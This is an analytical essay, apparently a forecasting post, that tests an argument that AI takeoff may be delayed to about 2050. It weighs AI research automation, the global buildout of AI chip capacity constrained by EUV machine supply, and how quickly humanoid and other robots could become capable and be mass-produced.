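But a conjecture has an exact statement, and a valid proof settles it. A model can try thousands of approaches, and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones with little compute. Nobody has stated the problem of learning at work so precisely. It isn't obvious which skills a system should learn, how quickly, or how much it may forget in exchange. Finding out whether a proposed method works also takes training runs, and if its benefits appear only at scale, a small test may make it look ineffective.

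The vague goal may be the smaller of these difficulties. Epoch AI's test had a clear goal, with a baseline to beat and a score for each attempt, and the models still failed. Like the search for a new learning method, though, the test gave slow, noisy feedback. Every attempt used chip time, and ordinary variation between runs could make a useless technique look good. Mathematics doesn't have this problem. The comparison is imperfect, because the models in Epoch AI's main test were older than those behind the latest proofs, but it suggests that success in mathematics won't automatically carry over to machine learning.

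Some parts of machine learning are closer to mathematics in this respect. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data are the kind an automated researcher could find just by trying things and measuring the results. AI could speed up this work a great deal even if progress toward new ways to learn had stalled.

### Whether the drought would be unprecedented

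Nesov's argument depends only on there being no breakthrough that changes how AI learns, and he defends even that as no more than "not too unlikely". His opening sentence on the subject, that "nothing substantively new gets invented until 2040-2050", can be read as the broader claim that nothing new of any kind appears. The reader who compared a drought until the 2040s with the whole period since the invention of flight also thought it would be the slowest stretch for computing methods since before the vacuum tube. This would be a strong objection if Nesov were making the broader claim.

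A stall in the narrower sense has rough precedents. Seven years passed between the Transformer in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024, and a gap from 2032 to 2045 would be nearly twice as long. Reasoning models use reinforcement learning on top of an ordinary Transformer, so they might count as a refinement. If they do, the field has gone nine years without a breakthrough, while AI has improved enormously.

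The compute used for leading models grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, which made new ideas easier to find and more valuable. Nesov expects much slower growth after 2032, which would make a stall more likely. But in the 2030s AI systems would also be doing research around the clock, probably with abilities well beyond those that produced the proofs of 2026. This second change looks more important, so a stall that lasts until the mid-2040s seems unlikely, though there is no good way to estimate the probability. Nesov's even odds of takeoff by 2032 imply only that it is below 50%, since a stall that continues past 2032 could still end before the mid-2040s.

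## The buildout of AI computing capacity, and why it may slow

Nesov's argument depends on robots only because he expects compute to grow much more slowly in the 2030s than it has since 2022. If the present pace continued, chip factories run by people would deliver the thousandfold increase in less than a decade.

### The record since 2022

Epoch AI estimates that in January 2026 the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Epoch AI calculates that their total computing power tripled during 2025. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7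 months, Epoch research finds*.

Changes in the pace of the buildout show up sooner in the capacity companies add each quarter than in total capacity. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in large numbers.

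The largest data centres have grown just as quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the record in electrical power at ten months, which implies that computing power per watt has risen by about 40% a year.

Nesov traced the same growth in the systems that train leading models. The last row is a projection he made in 2025.

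| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Training run it allows (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, since compute per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold a year. Training runs may have grown less than the systems did. Nesov's later estimate for a leading run in 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third of what the 2026 system would allow.

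### How demand reshaped the supply chain

The robot argument is based on the order of events in this buildout. Demand for chips jumped after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and suppliers then spent years catching up. In a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that companies first ran short of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, then of electricity and data centres, and then of the chips themselves.

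The order follows from how long each thing takes to build. Amazon has put up a data centre in eight months, but a chip factory takes two to three years, and the machines inside it can take even longer. Suppliers were also slow to believe the demand, since many had lived through earlier booms that ended badly. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia would plan for a little less than AI companies asked for, and some firms further down the chain would prepare for half.

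AI companies got much of their early chip supply by taking over factory capacity that phone and PC makers had used. Dylan Patel thinks there is little more to take. Nvidia is already the largest customer of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips, and of the memory maker SK Hynix.

ASML, at the far end of the supply chain, was the last to respond. In April 2026 it expected to ship 60 of its standard EUV machines that year, 25% more than in 2025 (implying 48 that year), and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. By July, ASML (2026) planned around 65 machines for 2026 and 30% more, about 85, for 2027. It was also studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October its chief executive said that even this would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for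 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML had started building a second large campus in September, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out.

Nesov's figure of five to six years fairly describes how long it took to build up data centres and chip orders, but the slowest supplier will need longer. If robots depend on a supplier like ASML, converting industry would take longer than the three to five years he gives.

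### Money and text

Nesov has given two separate reasons for a slowdown. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the main limit is money. He thought a company might just manage to pay $140 billion for a training system in 2028. On the same trend, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he didn't expect anyone to pay that unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate the next 2,000-fold would take 22 years, until 2050. (The robot argument reaches the same year by a different calculation.)

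Readers thought Nesov had overstated the slowdown, because chip companies earn very large profits and may have to cut their prices when growth slows. Nesov answered that removing all the avoidable profit would make a training system perhaps 60% cheaper, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another estimate in the comments uses physical production. If each year factories process 30% more silicon and each piece of silicon does 20% more calculation, compute grows 1.56-fold a year (1.3 × 1.2), and the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years.

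Training text may run out at around the same time. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many leading models are sparse: they use only a small part of their network for each token. Sparsity saves compute but requires more training text. By Nesov's estimate, a very sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally be trained on 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Companies can repeat good text about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit. The 2028 system would ideally be trained on 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated fourteen times.

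The text shortage now looks less serious than it did in 2025. Nesov also saw signs then that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, in which case it could not replace pretraining on new text. In the experiments he cited, models with this extra training did better than the original models when given a few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to explain if reinforcement learning adds so little.

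Funding for the buildout still looks uncertain. Nesov says in the comments on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* that spending has reached about a trillion dollars a year. It can stay that high only while investors expect AI to earn the money back.

A crash before general AI arrives would push Nesov's bound later. Companies would put off the larger models that he expects to automate the training loop, and investors who had lost money on data centres might be slow to pay for robot factories.

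### From EUV machines to gigawatts

In 2026 Nesov shifted the argument from money to chip supply. A chip factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, building up the circuits in layers. The finest layers require an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the pattern by bouncing light off a patterned mirror called a mask. The number of EUV machines therefore limits how many leading-edge chips the world can make in a year.

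Dylan Patel calculated that making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre takes about three and a half EUV machines running for a year. The chips require about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 wafers of an older type and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each advanced wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles around 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5.

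He estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026 and would have about 700 by 2030. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, at three and a half machines per gigawatt. In March he expected ASML to ship only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. ASML now hopes to reach that rate in 2028. If shipments reach 110 that year and stay there, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 210 to 220 gigawatts a year, which is only slightly more than he estimated.

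These figures assume that every EUV machine is used to make AI chips, leaving none for phones and laptops. They also assume that companies can afford the buildout. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion, so adding 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion a year, ten times what the whole buildout costs now. Unless AI revenue grows enormously, a lack of money will limit the buildout before a shortage of EUV machines does.

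By the same arithmetic, the machines of early 2026 could already have made 70 to 85 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. That is far more than the about 10 gigawatts of AI chips then installed, even allowing for the lower speed of older machines, so AI had evidently been using a small part of the machines' capacity. AI's share still had a lot of room to grow, more than Dylan Patel's remark about phones and PCs suggests. But once AI has most of the machines, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as the number of machines and the output of each one.

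ASML can't easily build several times as many machines. The light source, which is made in San Diego, works by hitting falling droplets of tin with a laser. The German company Zeiss supplies about 18 mirrors for each machine, and Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute parts. Patel thinks it would take years to train enough specialists for a much larger output, however much ASML spent. Robots might eventually help build the machines, but they would need good chips first.

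### Yearly production and the installed stock

The 200 gigawatts figure is for chips produced in a year, not the total in use. An EUV machine works for many years, so the number of machines in factories determines how many chips the world makes each year. Those chips add to the ones already running in data centres, so the installed stock can keep growing for some years after annual production stops growing.

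That growth also stops eventually, because companies retire old chips. Suppose chip production grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and then stays flat, and companies retire each chip after five years. If production in 2028 is 100, the stock changes as follows.

| Year | Chips made | Chips in use at year's end | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 165 | 150% |
| 2029 | 100 | 262 | 59% |
| 2030 | 100 | 356 | 36% |
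| 2031 | 100 | 440 | 24% |
| 2032 | 100 | 500 | 14% |
| 2033 | 100 | 500 | 0% |

While chip production grows quickly, retired chips hardly affect total capacity, because few were made five years earlier. If production stayed flat after 2028, companies would be retiring the large output of 2028 by 2033, and every new chip would replace an old one. This is why Nesov expects a mild slowdown from 2028 and a much stronger one from 2032. He expects production to keep rising slowly, so growth in capacity would slow more gradually than in this example.

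AI progress would probably slow some time after compute growth does. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of the chips they have.

### Reasons to expect a milder slowdown

ASML may exceed its current plans. It has been raising output inside its existing buildings, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and the new campus will add to that. Its machines also keep improving. Dylan Patel says their capabilities have more than doubled as the price has risen from about $150 million towards $400 million, and his estimate leaves out further improvement for simplicity. But Nesov points out that each new generation of chips needs more EUV passes per wafer, which offsets some of the gain.

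In September 2026 Samsung and TSMC agreed to adopt ASML's newest machines, called high-NA, which can print finer detail. Intel already uses them for some layers of a laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). For now they are poorly suited to AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia design chips as large as standard EUV machines can print, about 800 square millimetres, but high-NA machines can print only smaller ones, according to Euronext. The chipmakers therefore also agreed to move to larger masks, which could raise output on the new machines by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

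The timing limits how much this helps. Samsung plans to use high-NA machines by 2028 and TSMC by 2030, according to Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*. TSMC (2026) aims to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and to be ready for production by 2033, after Nesov's strong slowdown would have begun. Even then, a 40% gain would be only about half a doubling.

A reader of the Twenty Years post also objected that although TSMC lacks enough cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where factories make chips, in 2026 and 2027, it has strong reason to avoid another shortage in 2028. The reader added that new chips will be faster and that other designers can take Nvidia's place if it stumbles. Google's TPU chips are the best example. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of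 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

More cleanrooms would remove one bottleneck, but chipmakers would still need EUV machines. Switching from Nvidia's chips to TPUs wouldn't help, because TSMC makes both with the same equipment. Huawei's chips don't depend on EUV, but its data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest. Dylan Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, though not many. Chipmakers could also build AI chips in older factories that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but the chips would be much less efficient, because AI models run on many chips and lose time whenever data passes between them.

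The strongest of these objections is that chips are getting faster. The 40% yearly gain in calculation per watt is recent, and nothing in the data suggests that it has ended. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much, so later gains should be smaller. Part of the recent improvement came from less precise arithmetic, and Rubin is already designed mainly for four-bit and six-bit numbers, so there is little precision left to cut.

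In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI expected growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold. Their reason was the length of training runs, not chip supply. Runs had been getting longer, which has to stop at some point because a company that trains for more than about six months delays its product and could have started later with better chips. They still expected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Nesov's figure of 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031 is almost on the same path, so the forecasts hardly differ for this decade.

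### How the pace changes the date

The slowdown matters to the bound because it determines how long it would take to get a thousand times more compute without robots. This table starts from 2032, the latest year Nesov gives for general AI.

| Yearly growth in compute | Basis for the rate | Years to a thousandfold increase | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Present growth in new capacity | 7.5 | about 2040 |
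| 1.56-fold | Reader's estimate from chip production | 15.5 | about 2048 |
| 1.4-fold | Falling prices alone | 20.5 | about 2053 |
| 1.2-fold | Growth in EUV machines in 2029, if ASML stops at 110 a year | 38 | about 2070 |

If compute kept growing at today's pace, the thousandfold increase would come ten years before robots could provide it. Even the slowdown in Nesov's 2025 post would delay it only until about 2053, three years after the robot date. Under the reader's milder version of the slowdown, it would come two years before the robot date. The comparison is rough because Nesov measures the thousandfold increase from what human industry can support in the late 2030s, which should be more than it supports in 2032.

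The robots therefore bring the date much closer only if growth falls well below 1.4-fold a year. That could easily happen, because the 1.4-fold trend comes from a period when smaller transistors still made each generation of chips much cheaper to run. If chip output grew only with the number of EUV machines, it would grow by about 20% in 2029 and 13% in 2032, unless ASML kept raising shipments every year.

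## From capable AI to mass-produced robots

Nesov allows two to three years for general AI to make robots useful for most kinds of work, and three to five more for industry to retool and make them in large numbers. Either estimate could be too short. The robots' bodies might not be good enough for the AI to use, and even after someone designs a good robot, manufacturers could need a long time to increase production from thousands a year to many millions.

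### Whether robots lack only good control

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots have long had good enough bodies and lacked only good control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines controlled by people have done skilled work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Remote control still took up a person's time, so it was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't go. If AI controlled the machines instead, using them would be worthwhile nearly everywhere.

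Binder also thinks simple hardware is enough for most work. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better. A humanoid robot has much the same parts as a car, so he expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars if it is made in the same numbers as cars. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

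The AI in Binder's argument is more capable than Nesov's. It can do every remote job, which Binder says would require continual learning, among other skills. Slow-learning AI lacks that skill. It might run a robot well in a factory it had trained for, but need another round of training to handle a new tool. Two to three years would allow 12 to 18 rounds at two months each, which could cover a lot of jobs if the robot bodies are good enough.

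If control is all that robots lack, they should already work well when people operate them remotely. A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* made this argument, noting that people get fairly good at operating an unfamiliar robot after a few hours of practice. The reader remembered an old video of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table.

Recent experience with humanoids is less encouraging. In April 2026, Reuters visited a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people wearing headsets guide humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates. A novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50, according to the investigation, which appears in SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

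Humans were controlling those robots, so the trouble must lie in the robots' bodies or in their connection to the trainers. The connection is probably a large part of it, because a trainer uses handheld controllers, while an AI could read every sensor and command every motor directly. Movements may also have to be cleaner to serve as training data than to get a crate onto a shelf. Even so, the result suggests that today's humanoids need better bodies as well as better control.

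### Touch, reliability and training data

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and an average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand. The most elaborate hand made by Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, has 94 touch sensors and lifts up to 4.5 kilograms, according to the prospectus for the company's share sale (Unitree, 2026).

AI could help design better robot hands by suggesting materials and layouts, but it would still have to wait for physical tests. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by the British research agency ARIA to make skins that sense force and artificial muscles that could replace motors and gearboxes. Testing whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use takes about a month. If general AI has to invent new hands before robots are useful, two to three years is a tight schedule.

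The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He thinks today's companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. No company has shown a robot picking up objects it can't see, or handling several small objects in one hand.

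Brooks also lists more basic problems. Humanoids run for minutes on a battery, can't get up after a fall and are unsafe to stand near while they walk. Factory robots must have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

If Brooks is right, robot hands may improve markedly by 2036 but will still be far less dexterous than human hands. That is two years after 2034, Nesov's latest date for useful robots. But Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels for feet, and often simple grippers or suction cups for hands. Binder points out that production needs dexterity today because engineers designed it for workers with hands. A robot could have a drill built into its arm instead of holding one, and a machine on a factory floor can stand on a solid base and plug into the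 wall. So human-level hands may not be necessary for most factory work, though they would matter more for repairs and construction.

Training data is a separate problem. Language models learned from text on the internet, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded movements. The analyst Poe Zhao gave Reuters industry estimates that robot makers have roughly 500,000 hours of high-quality data and may need 100 million. He thinks neither money nor large numbers of robots can close the gap quickly. But 50,000 people working full time would put in 100 million hours in a year, and a government could afford to pay them. The bigger difficulty is that most attempts at places like Liuzhou produce nothing usable.

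Data about how people behave may be a cheaper substitute. In September 2026 the American company Figure published tests of humanoids that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The data alone made a large difference, but a robot that fails to finish 44% of its tasks still needs a person nearby.

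### Paid work and buyers in 2026

The humanoids that work in factories mostly repeat one task at one station. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials in garment factories, where Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing. They succeed 97% of the time with a single type of fabric and product. On a seat-belt parts line, another company's robot taps holes in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Galbot's wheeled robots pick medicines from shelves in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. They take about a minute per item and succeed more than 95% of the time.

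Those are the makers' own figures for tasks that suit their robots. Results on ordinary factory work are much worse. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) reports that the large manufacturer UBTech said in early 2026 that its humanoids were half as efficient as people. The Economist's *China humanoid robotics lead the world leveraging a deep supply chain* puts them at 30–40% of human efficiency for carrying boxes. A worker at Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots there reached 20% of human speed or output on simple tasks, but might catch up in two to three years.

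Working at half the human pace for 40 hours a week, Binder's $30,000 robot would take 50 weeks to pay for itself instead of six. Aitu estimates 18 months for its own robots. A factory might accept a payback period that long, but demand would be far below the overwhelming level that Nesov's argument requires.

Factories also have better machines than humanoids for much of this work. China's manufacturers use about 2 million industrial robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Geely, a carmaker that tested UBTech's humanoids, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key tasks on its assembly line.

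Most humanoids go to buyers who don't need them to be productive. Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) finds most of the machines in labs and showrooms. Unitree gets 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education and only about 9% from industry, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Unitree's prospectus, as quoted by the technology site Live in the Future, attributes 50–70% of that industrial revenue to robots that greet visitors and give company tours. That leaves perhaps 3–5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) reports that, according to Unitree, buyers outside universities mostly want its robots "for show".

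Governments account for much of the remaining demand. Reuters counted at least $230 million of Chinese state purchases of humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* cites Financial Times figures that about three-quarters of Chinese demand comes from education and research. Some of these buyers are state-backed training centres that sell data back to the robot makers, so part of the demand comes indirectly from the industry itself.

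None of this contradicts Nesov, who doesn't expect generally useful robots before 2030. But it means current sales growth is poor evidence that his conversion period is about to start.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Even robots that could do most kinds of work would need people for the rest. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, debated when AI might become self-sufficient, with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

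They disagree mainly about the robots' bodies. Cotra leans towards thinking poor brains hold humanoids back more than poor bodies do. Lee thinks the hands are far from good enough and worries even more about repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. His example is Starship's delivery robots, small wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements. Six years earlier they already worked well and seemed to need no breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere.

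Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. Replacing Nesov's five-year conversion period with Lee's estimate would move the bound from 2050 to between 2055 and 2065.

Lee also expects machines to take over 95–99% of a typical job and a person to do the rest. These people would be needed all over the world, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. This is a serious problem for self-sufficiency, but less of one for Nesov's argument, which only requires industry to grow a thousandfold. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. If people had to do one task in 100, production could grow a hundredfold, which is more than six of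 Nesov's ten doublings.

Lee also objects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of us might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the skill isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Slow-learning AI would be bad at trial and error, but in Nesov's scenario the human experts are still there to teach it.

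Cotra says she would expect robots to take longer if general-purpose robotics stopped improving over the next couple of years. Lee says rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. That number is now growing very fast, but mostly because of purchases by labs and showrooms, which can tolerate robots that often break down.

### How fast factories could make robots

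*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers only manufacturing. It assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no obstacle, and that human engineers and workers still run the factories. Denain and Rivière ask how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 under these conditions.

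| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 after the jump in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no range given |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no range given |
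| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

These ranges are based partly on past emergencies. The next table shows the factor by which yearly output was growing before and after each jump in demand.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
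| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical speed-up, leaving out the highest and lowest cases. Applying this range to robots for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They point out that demand for robots that could replace manual workers might be far larger than any of these shocks. But investors can't order whole industries to change what they make, as a government can in wartime.

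Their lower figures in the first table come from looking at what would slow production. Building factories would cause some delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money isn't a constraint. Elsewhere a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, which isn't many for a major industry.

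The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six for joints such as the thighs, which caps output at 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, set the same limit, since 2 million are made each year and each robot needs four. Even these limits assume that no other industry uses any of them. If suppliers made enough reducers, torque sensors would be the next limit, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

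Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could at least triple the number of reducers each robot needs. The two halves of Nesov's premise are therefore in some tension, because more dexterous robots are harder to mass-produce.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could rise 10 to 30 times if demand jumped. Building new factories would take much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Reaching more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would require unusual luck with reducers, and probably simple hands.

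Production in 2026 has roughly followed the six-month doubling time. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 humanoids and, from Counterpoint Research, more than 22,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body of over 40,000 for China alone. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), a yearly rate of about 64,000. If the pace continues, that rate would double three more times by early 2028, reaching the 500,000 a year that current reducer output allows.

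Assembly may be getting easier more quickly than the study assumed. The parts maker Lingyi told reporters that its Beijing factory went from planning to production in four months. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one company made 5,000 consumer robots in two weeks.

### The scale of the car industry

Nesov assumes that the conversion period ends with a robot industry about as big as carmaking, which takes in two to three trillion dollars a year. At Binder's price of $30,000, matching that revenue would take sales of 67 to 100 million robots a year, close to the number of cars and trucks the world makes now. Sales of 10 million a year would bring in only $300 billion.

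Three years after demand jumps, robot production in Denain and Rivière's plausible range would still be three or four doublings short of the scale of carmaking. If output then doubled every year, the industry would reach that scale six to seven years after the jump, and Nesov's bound would move to about 2052. If production at the three-year mark were only at the level they call clearly achievable, the industry would get there eight to nine years after the jump with the same growth, and the bound would move to about 2054.

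But these figures start from the small industry of 2027, when Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Nesov places the jump in demand between 2030 and 2034. BofA Global Research forecasts 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, six times the 2027 figure. If growth after the jump were equally fast from that larger base, output would reach 30 to 60 million a year after three years and the scale of carmaking within five. Nesov's estimate of three to five years is therefore reasonable if companies make a million or more humanoids a year before general AI can run them well.

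Humanoids are also only part of the robot supply. If AI controls them, ordinary robotic arms can do much of the work, and companies already make about 36 times as many arms as humanoids. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could cut the doubling time for annual arm production from eight years to between 10 and 16 months. At those rates, manufacturers would make roughly 3 to 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030.

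Most importantly, Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots and the factories that make them. They expect such robots to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Leaving out this effect is reasonable for the early years, when there are few capable robots, but it would matter a great deal by the end of a five-year conversion period.

How much work the robots would do depends on how long they last. If 80 million robots worked around the clock at human speed, they would work as many hours as about 340 million people on 40-hour weeks. At the 30–40% efficiency of today's box-carrying robots, that falls to the equivalent of 100–130 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so one year's output of robots would replace only a small share of them. The total would build up to a significant share, as Nesov assumes, if the robots lasted five years,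 but not if they wore out after one. Lee's point about repairs therefore matters for Nesov's argument even if the robots are cheap and capable.

### Robots and the compute buildout

Nesov models the conversion period on the five or six years of the compute buildout. Robots should be easier to make than AI chips but may be harder to sell.

A company may spend three years planning an automated warehouse, whereas customers could start using ChatGPT in minutes, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months. The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* gives the example of Kroger, an American supermarket chain that decided in 2025 to close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Kroger had bought a huge amount of equipment in advance, which pays off only if the demand forecast is right. A humanoid that can take over a person's job without changes to the building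 should be less risky, since a company can try one before buying more. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive. The same delay would be a large error in Nesov's estimate, because he allows only three to five years for the whole conversion.

Robot makers have much less money than AI companies, but they also need much less. The compute buildout costs about a trillion dollars a year. Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, expected its share sale in August 2026 to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, or $0.9 billion, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Yet by September 2025 Unitree had spent only 10.3 million yuan, about $1.5 million, on the machinery it owned, which is at most a hundredth of the price of a single EUV machine. With that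 machinery, it had made 3,701 humanoids and over 21,000 four-legged robots in nine months. The $1.5 million doesn't cover its buildings, which it rents, or the machines of the companies that supply most of its mechanical parts.

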